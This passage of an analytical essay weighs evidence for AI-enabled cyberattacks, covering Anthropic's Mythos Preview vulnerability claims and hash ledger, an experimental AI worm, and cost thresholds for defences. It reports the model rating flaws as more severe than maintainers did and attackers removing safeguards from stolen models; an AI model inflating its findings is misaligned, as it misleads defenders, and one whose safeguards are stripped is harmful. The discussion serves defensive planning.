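By 31 October MIT had replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine reported that MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's summary presented the 80% figure as fact, and a single total for two years cannot show an increase.

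The critics showed that the figure had no support, but not that the true share is close to zero. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, but a victim usually cannot tell whether a criminal used a model to write an email or fix some code. TechRadar and Techzine also reported that Google's AI search summary had rejected the figure, but the summary may have repeated the critics, so it is not independent evidence.

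Disclosing interests would not have caught this error by itself, because the title page already listed the authors' employers. Gooding complains that readers took MIT's name as a sign of peer review and could not see who had funded or checked the work. MIT's cybersecurity programme is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers. A visible interest is a reason to look harder, and in this case checking the table and its footnotes would have been enough to find the error.

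### Evidence that researchers have to withhold

Researchers who find unpatched flaws have good reason not to publish their evidence, since the details would help attackers. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders could examine very few.

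Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared the announcement to a highlight reel and asked how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. This agreement rate does not answer the question, because Anthropic sent the contractors only the findings it considered most severe.

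One way to check a secret claim is to give selected outsiders access. Project Glasswing let roughly 50 organisations, chosen by Anthropic, run the model on their own software, whose weak points they know better than anyone. But Anthropic at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May it began to let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, Quartz (2026) reported. Until then, the arrangement helped the partners repair their software but gave everyone else little evidence.

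A government institute can be more independent. AISI ran Mythos Preview on its own simulated networks and published the failures along with the successes. It found the model more capable than its predecessors, in a field that was already improving quickly, which is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out attacks. But AISI's published tests did not cover flaws in browsers and operating systems, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about thousands of such flaws. An institute also depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

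A developer that withholds evidence of a software flaw can let outsiders check later that it had the evidence, by publishing a hash of it in advance. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work back from it to the contents, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. In April Anthropic published hashes of the withheld reports and exploits that its technical post mentioned, a small fraction of what it was withholding. Once the people who maintain the software have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can release the file, and outsiders can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash does not show whether the contents are any good, and that the file could even be empty.

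Anthropic has since extended this into a public ledger with 7,349 entries. Under the rules in *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic cannot delete a hash, so it cannot quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves out most of what the models flag.

The table compares the totals Help Net Security reported for 22 May with those Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November. The November totals combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models.

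| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

These figures partly resolve the question about false alarms. Outside firms have confirmed about 6,000 findings, so the claim of "thousands" would be right even if every unreviewed finding were false. Anthropic hired the firms itself, but the maintainers' 629 repairs don't depend on the firms' judgement.

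The 94.2% is a poor estimate for the other 31,590 findings. Echo, a software security company that Help Net Security cites, doubts that the reviewed findings were a random sample, and Anthropic says it gives priority to severe ones. The percentage also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the same outside check.

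The severity ratings have held up less well. Of the first 27 flaws to receive CVE identifiers, Mythos rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed it. Their ratings differed from the model's in 14 of the 27 cases, and the model's was higher in 13 of those. Garrity later found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a larger group of flaws as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April the contractors had agreed with the model far more often. Maintainers may know more about how people use their software. For example, the model described a critical flaw in Temporal Server, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal login.

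Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws in late August, while the ledger showed only 202. Garrity questioned the confirmation rate too, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than repaired ones. That objection is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details produces a new hash. But Garrity was right to doubt the counts in general. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

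In June, Schneier on Security called it strange that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws, and by November they had still repaired only 12% of those reported. This doesn't show that the rest are false, because repairs take time and maintainers have more reports than usual. Early counts can be very misleading for the same reason. Live in the Future reported that VulnCheck could publicly tie only one CVE identifier to Glasswing, but by November Anthropic counted 230.

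Data from other organisations also suggest that something changed. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major software organisations disclosed, and the total for June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI warns that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws, and its count does not show which AI models, if any, found the flaws.

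### Who should carry the burden of proof

People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about whether to act on them. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that very high standards of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks. They cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and let outsiders examine models.

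The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", the risk of acting either too early or too late. This dilemma is especially serious for worms because they can do harm quickly. WannaCry did most of its damage within days. A government that waited for an AI worm to appear in the field would get proof of the threat at almost the same time as the damage occurred.

Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, paid for by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey contained no evidence of such attacks. Beaumont argues that real ransomware cases mostly begin with stolen passwords and accounts that lack a second login check, so attention to AI could draw money away from those problems. The survey didn't measure spending, so it doesn't show that this has happened. But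 security teams have little time to spare. In a survey of more than 80 US security leaders by Echo, 37% said that finding more flaws than they could repair was their biggest barrier to making the software they rely on more secure. A team that worked through Mythos's findings in order of the model's own ratings would start with several flaws that don't deserve priority.

A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Such motives are easy to find. Schneier on Security called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and Live in the Future mentioned Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complains that cybersecurity marketers keep announcing an AI revolution in cybercrime, although criminals usually innovate because an old source of income has closed. The critics have interests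 too. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells data on which flaws matter, and Echo sells software security. Companies can also profit from playing a danger down, as the tobacco example shows.

Much of this dispute comes from treating the burden of proof as a single threshold. Suppose that a defensive measure costs C and would prevent a share e of a loss L. If the attack has probability p, the measure is worth its cost when

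p > C / (eL)

With invented figures, a $20,000 measure that would halve a $4 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 1%. A $1 million programme with the same effect would need a chance above 50%, so the same laboratory result could justify the first and not the second. People can misuse a harm claim by choosing a loss, L, large enough to justify any expense, so the size of the loss needs evidence as much as the probability does.

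### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

"Possible", "real" and "imminent" are too vague to use in that formula. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with their own reports, and the US standard for analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines terms of likelihood as probability ranges. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, and "almost certain" 95–99%.

Analysts state their confidence separately from the likelihood of an event. Confidence describes the evidence behind an estimate, including how good the sources are, whether they are independent, and how much the analyst had to assume. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or can think an event very likely based on weak evidence, so that the next report might overturn the estimate. The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because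 readers tend to confuse them.

Anthropic's April announcement made several claims and stated them all with the same certainty. An analyst with the evidence available by November might separate them as follows.

| Part of the claim | Likelihood | Confidence and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models have found thousands of real flaws | Almost certain | High. Outside firms confirmed 6,009, and maintainers have repaired 629. |
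| Mythos Preview alone has found thousands | Very likely | Moderate. Firms had confirmed 1,726 of its findings by May, with 21,119 still unreviewed, but later totals include other models. |
| Many of the flaws are critical | Likely | Low. Only one of eight critical ratings survived. Anthropic expected more than a thousand critical flaws, and one in eight of those would still be over a hundred. |
| The flaws include some in every major operating system and browser | Likely | Low. Anthropic's public ledger covers open-source software, so outsiders cannot use it to check Windows or macOS. |

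## What should defenders do before the evidence is settled?

A company can calculate how likely an AI worm attack would have to be for a given defence to be worth its price, even though nobody can yet say how likely such an attack is. The dispute over the laboratory evidence matters a great deal for a product that only stops AI worms, but hardly matters for many ordinary defences because they are worth their price even if an attack is very unlikely.

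### The break-even probability

A measure that costs C and would prevent a share e of the loss L from an attack is worth taking early when the probability of the attack is above C / (eL).

A measure that costs $100,000 a year and would prevent 30% of a $10 million loss would save $3 million if the attack came. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above 3.3%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an AI worm is that likely.

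Now suppose that the same measure also saves $80,000 a year by stopping ordinary attacks, such as break-ins with stolen passwords. Protection against AI worms then has to be worth only the remaining $20,000, and the break-even probability falls to 0.7%. If B is the yearly saving on ordinary attacks, the break-even probability is

(C − B) / (eL)

If a security measure would prevent more losses from known attacks than it costs, it is worth buying even if no AI worm ever appears. A company therefore needs little evidence of the new threat before it adopts such a measure, but much more before it buys one that only works against AI worms.

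The benefits of different measures overlap. If two measures each prevent 30% of whatever loss would otherwise occur, the second applies only to the 70% that remains after the first, so it prevents 21% of the original loss. If the second measure costs $100,000 and has no other benefits, it would break even at 4.8%. A company that buys everything on a list of recommendations will get less from each later purchase than if it had bought that measure alone.

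Most official advice concerns measures that are useful even without AI-enabled attacks. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which six agency heads from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US signed in June, urges organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with outdated equipment, control access more tightly and prepare for incidents. It describes these actions as "not new" but "now urgent". The statement also predicts that AI will transform cyberattacks within months, but offers no data to support this. An organisation can doubt the forecast and still follow the advice, because all five actions help against ordinary attackers.

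### Segmentation and login controls

Network segmentation divides a network so that a machine in one part can reach only a few machines in the others. In the Toronto experiment, each of the 33 machines could reach all the rest, giving 528 possible connections. Splitting them into three isolated groups of 11 would have left 165. A worm that started in one group could then have captured at most 11 machines, unless something linked the groups. Real companies can rarely separate their machines this completely, because staff need shared files and administrators need to reach every machine.

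Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation, which means putting barriers inside a network, and "zero trust", which means checking a user's identity and permissions at every request, even one from inside the network. Their experiment tested neither measure. An older worm, NotPetya, provides better evidence for segmentation. Halstead and Righetti note that the worm reached the shipping company Maersk through software on a single computer in the company's Ukrainian operation, and that it spread within companies' networks rather than between them. Segmentation would have limited the damage from this real attack, which involved no AI.

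A company can start with its most critical systems, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends. It also advises separating the machines used to develop software from those that run the live service, and restricting suppliers' remote access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) tells organisations to verify that their barriers work. This check matters because one forgotten connection can undo an expensive project.

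Login controls probably have the lowest break-even probability. They include a different password for every system, a second login check, and accounts that can do no more than their users need. Stolen passwords helped the Toronto worm move between machines and featured in most of the observed campaigns. Nicolas Papernot told the University of Toronto that weak passwords and careless set-up are human errors that no software update can fix. Some field evidence also supports a second login check, since login controls stopped the Hermes agent and forced its operator to take over.

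### Faster patching

Few organisations have time to repair every flaw at once, and attackers use only a few per cent of published flaws. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, therefore ordered civilian federal agencies to sort flaws by urgency (*BOD 26-04*, 2026). Urgency depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success would give the attacker partial or total control.

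Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and check whether an intruder got in before the repair (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade (Nextgov, *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, 2026). At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

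The question about automation may become harder to answer as AI improves, because a better model might make it possible to automate attacks on a flaw that only a skilled person could exploit last year. CISA would then have to revise its answers for old flaws as well as judge new ones, and more flaws would fall under the three-day deadline.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, already expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Verizon figures cited by CISA officials support his doubts. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days. The directive might improve these results by letting agencies postpone less important work, but the deadlines won't give them more staff.

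The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to uncover so many flaws that organisations will face a "patch wave". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency advises them to start with equipment on the edge of the network and work inwards. It also wants them to install updates by default, except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Faulty updates can take a service offline, so the Australian Signals Directorate asks boards to accept brief outages in order to patch quickly.

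Faster patching of exposed systems is easy to justify, because ordinary criminals rely heavily on old flaws and a worm has fewer machines to work from if some of its targets are up to date. Rushing out every update on every machine is harder to justify. Patching would not have been enough against the Toronto worm, which was about as successful against general weaknesses as against published flaws.

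### Monitoring that someone can act on

Conventional antivirus software looks for known malicious code, so it is of limited use against a worm that writes new commands for each target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends switching to systems that look for unusual behaviour. The Toronto worm behaved unusually in many ways, and Guan and colleagues mention its odd network connections and the stolen logins it tried on one machine after another. Forrester thinks the prototype would probably have been easy to detect in a real company.

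Guan and colleagues caution that a criminal's version might not show the same signs as the prototype, so a company should not buy a monitoring system just because it would have caught the prototype. A better reason to buy one is that human intruders also try stolen passwords on many machines, so monitoring for that behaviour has a substantial benefit whether a person or a program is using the password.

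Most of the cost of monitoring software is staff time. If a system examines 100,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 100 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours, more than two people can do in a working day. A company without those people will get little from the software. Automation can help, but a program that disconnects machines by mistake can also do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests automating only narrow responses that staff have approved in advance and can reverse.

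### Old devices and new products

Some devices are permanently vulnerable because their manufacturers no longer issue updates. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends replacing or isolating such equipment where possible. These two options differ greatly in cost.

In an invented example, a hospital might isolate its old scanners for $50,000 and prevent 24% of a $10 million loss from an attack, or replace them for $2 million and prevent 30%. Isolation would break even if the chance of an attack in the coming year were 2.1%. Replacement would cost $1.95 million more and prevent only another $600,000 in losses, so even a certain attack that year would not justify the extra spending. If the new scanners lasted ten years, the extra spending would break even at about a 33% chance of an attack each year. The hospital may want new scanners for their better images,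 but the AI threat adds little to the case for buying them.

A service that has to be reachable from the internet cannot be isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate gives its strongest advice about unsupported internet-facing services, and asks boards to treat removing or replacing them as much more urgent.

Specialised products are the hardest purchase to justify. Aviatrix, a network security company, has presented the Toronto prototype as a reason to invest in "AI-aware security solutions". If a product that stopped only AI worms cost $100,000 a year and prevented an extra 5% of a $10 million loss, it would break even if the chance of an AI worm causing that loss were 20% a year. The seller also could not demonstrate the 5%, because nobody has captured an AI worm from a real network to test the product against.

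AI tools with wider uses could pay for themselves by stopping ordinary attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using supervised AI to find flaws in an organisation's own code and to help analyse security logs, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends "AI-native defences" more generally. But these tools also create work. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, a report on a pilot in several departments, stresses that AI's findings must not overwhelm the people who review and repair flaws. A team that can fix 20 flaws a month gains little from a tool that finds 500, unless the tool also helps the team choose which ones to fix.

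The Australian government sensibly advises its agencies to put short-term security fundamentals in place before adopting AI defences, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the agencies do not need access to the most advanced AI to stay protected.

### When waiting pays

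The break-even rule compares buying a measure now with never buying it. A company can also wait for more evidence before deciding. This ability to invest later without committing now is called a real option. Companies usually cannot recover money spent on security, so Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003) that it can be rational to hold back part of the budget until a breach or other news shows where to spend it.

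Consider a $1 million programme that would prevent $3 million in losses if a threat turned out to be serious, and nothing if it did not. If the two outcomes were equally likely, buying the programme now would be worth $500,000 on average. But suppose that a year's wait would settle the question. By waiting, the company would avoid wasting $1 million if the threat was not serious. If the threat was serious, it would lose whatever the programme would have saved during the delay. If q is the chance that the threat is serious and D is the saving lost through the delay, waiting is better when

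(1 − q)C > qD

In this example, the company should wait if D is less than $1 million, even though buying the programme now would also be worthwhile.

D might be small for a slow threat, such as the household worm that Zhou and Freeman expect, but it could be nearly the whole $3 million for a fast one. WannaCry struck 28 days after the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit it used. A company that began a six-month segmentation project on the day of the leak would have finished about five months too late. When the damage comes before the defence can be ready, waiting has no value and the original break-even rule applies.

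Lead times therefore matter as much as cost. A company can close an unnecessary port in minutes, so it loses little by waiting for better evidence, but it also saves little because the measure is so inexpensive. Replacing old systems is slow, which may be why the Australian guidance for company boards makes it a short-term priority, just behind reducing exposure and software flaws (Gliddon, 2026, *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance*). Software makers face the longest delays. The NCSC wants them to adopt designs that prevent memory errors, which can mean rewriting large amounts of code, and they cannot do that in response to an attack already under way.

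Waiting is also riskier if attackers catch up quickly with the best AI. The Australian Signals Directorate says it is "no longer safe" to assume that attackers will be many months behind, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. It cites researchers who have reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Finding a flaw is a much smaller job than running a worm, so this is weak evidence about worms, but it is better evidence that a company should not count on a long warning.

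Some preparation makes it safer to postpone the expensive measures. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing whether staff can quickly block network traffic, reset every password, and restore systems from protected backups. These drills cost little and are useful in any serious incident. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, which would leave a practised team time to isolate it. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models and hardware get faster, so a team that needs three days to respond may eventually be too slow.

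### Organisations with few staff

Many organisations still lack basic security measures. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a UK government survey of businesses, which found that only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

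Murphy and Stone argue that spending so little on security may have been a reasonable bet. Skilled attackers were scarce, so many vulnerable companies were not worth their time. AI could end that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. The argument fits the French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations alone, but it is a forecast, and attackers still need something to gain from a cheap attack.

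For an organisation like this, the cost of a new measure includes the work it displaces. If one overworked administrator spends a week on AI worms, something else does not get done. Suppose a measure costs $20,000 and would prevent 10% of a $2 million loss, or $200,000. It seems to break even if the loss has a 10% chance of happening. But if the work displaces backup tests that would have saved $60,000, the true cost is $80,000 and the break-even probability is 40%. Cormac Herley's distinction between one-time and daily effort is especially important here, because in a small team a daily task displaces other work every day.

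Measures that run automatically are the best choice for such teams. Automatic updates and a second login check take some work to set up and relatively little afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests considering cloud services whose providers fix flaws for the customer. It wrote that advice for governments and large enterprises, but the advice may suit small organisations even better if they choose a trustworthy provider.

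Agencies can reduce the burden on defenders by telling them what to postpone. CISA's directive does this explicitly, and CISA (2026) recommends the directive's approach to organisations outside the government. The FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, instead issued a joint statement on AI and cyber resilience with the Bank of England and the Treasury, and noted that the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations.

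Companies may still spend too little from society's point of view, because they are rarely liable for the harm a breach does to their customers. Suppose a breach would cost a company $200,000 and its customers $800,000, and a $30,000 measure would halve both losses. The measure would save the company money on average only if the chance of a breach were above 30%, but it would save the company and its customers money overall if the chance were above 6%. This gap gives governments a reason to require or subsidise basic measures, even when companies have judged their own risks correctly.

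### Thresholds for AI developers

AI developers also have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. Several have adopted safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Halstead and Righetti report that California and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to publish and follow such frameworks.

The thresholds mostly concern capability, because a developer has to decide before outsiders have used the model. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level if it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reached "Critical" if it could produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack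 on such targets given only a general goal. A model at "High" needed safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needed them during development.

A model's success on an undefended test network is weak evidence that it meets the conditions for well-defended targets. Zero Energy is much better evidence, although nobody responded to the attack there.

Halstead and Righetti propose a threshold closer to actual harm, taken from their survey. A model crosses it when moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits with its help. They estimate that crossing it could add billions of dollars a year in worm damage if the model were widely available without safeguards. Their test measures what people can do with a model, but it takes about three months. A developer that wanted to release a model next month would need a quicker test that reliably predicted the longer test's result.

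After a model is released, evidence of misuse can guide safeguards. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic used their study of banned accounts to improve its detection of high-risk users. The company also blocks some requests in real time, such as those for ransomware, and has a verification programme that lets defenders do work that would otherwise look suspicious.

Those controls depend on the developer running the model. Guan and colleagues point out that even perfect controls of this kind would not stop a worm that uses a downloaded model. The real-options argument therefore favours waiting before an open-weight release, since a developer can publish the parameters later but can never withdraw them. But waiting also keeps the model from defenders, who use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in to its own systems when the safeguards on US models hindered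 the work. Papernot, whose worm ran on an open-weight model, told the University of Toronto that the solutions will involve making more open-source models available.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about this choice. The question assumed that AI had reached the elite-exploit threshold, and compared two alternatives with open-weight release without safeguards. In the first, the developer would keep the model on its own computers, train it to refuse harmful requests, and protect it against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted bug-hunting organisations would get unrestricted access for four months while the public had only a safeguarded version, and then the developer would release the model openly.

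The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. Respondents generally thought safeguards would work best against less skilled attackers. Many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, and some thought the eventual open release would cancel the benefit.

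The survey was so small that the respondents' reasons are more useful than the medians. Later evidence supports their doubts about the four-month head start. Project Glasswing gave defenders a similar head start in April 2026, but by 2 November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Users then have to install the fixes. If that took 43 days, the median for flaws already in CISA's catalogue, it would use up more than a third of the four months.

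A developer could instead end the head start once maintainers have repaired a stated share of the serious flaws. That would tie the release to the protection the head start is supposed to provide, but a few slow maintainers could delay the release indefinitely, so the developer would also need a final date.

### What should change the priorities

Defenders can decide in advance how they would respond to new evidence. These observations would matter most:

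- **A confirmed AI worm on victims' machines.** If investigators showed that a model was choosing the targets or working out how to break in, single-purpose defences would become much easier to justify.
- **A leak of the Toronto harness, or publication of an equally good one.** Companies should then speed up segmentation and repairs without waiting for victims.
- **An independent trial on a segmented network with staff who respond.** If the worm spread anyway, the priority of new defences should rise. If staff repeatedly contained it, ordinary measures would deserve the money.
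- **More attackers using AI to move between machines.** Few of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study did so, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A sustained rise at several AI companies would strengthen the case for segmentation and login controls. A rise at one company might reflect better detection.
- **Small models tested on real household devices.** Success against devices with ordinary security would make isolating or replacing cheap gadgets more urgent. Repeated failure by the best small models would make it less so.
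- **The results of an organisation's own drills.** If staff cannot isolate an infected machine within a day or restore their backups, fixing that should come before any new product, whatever happens in the laboratory.
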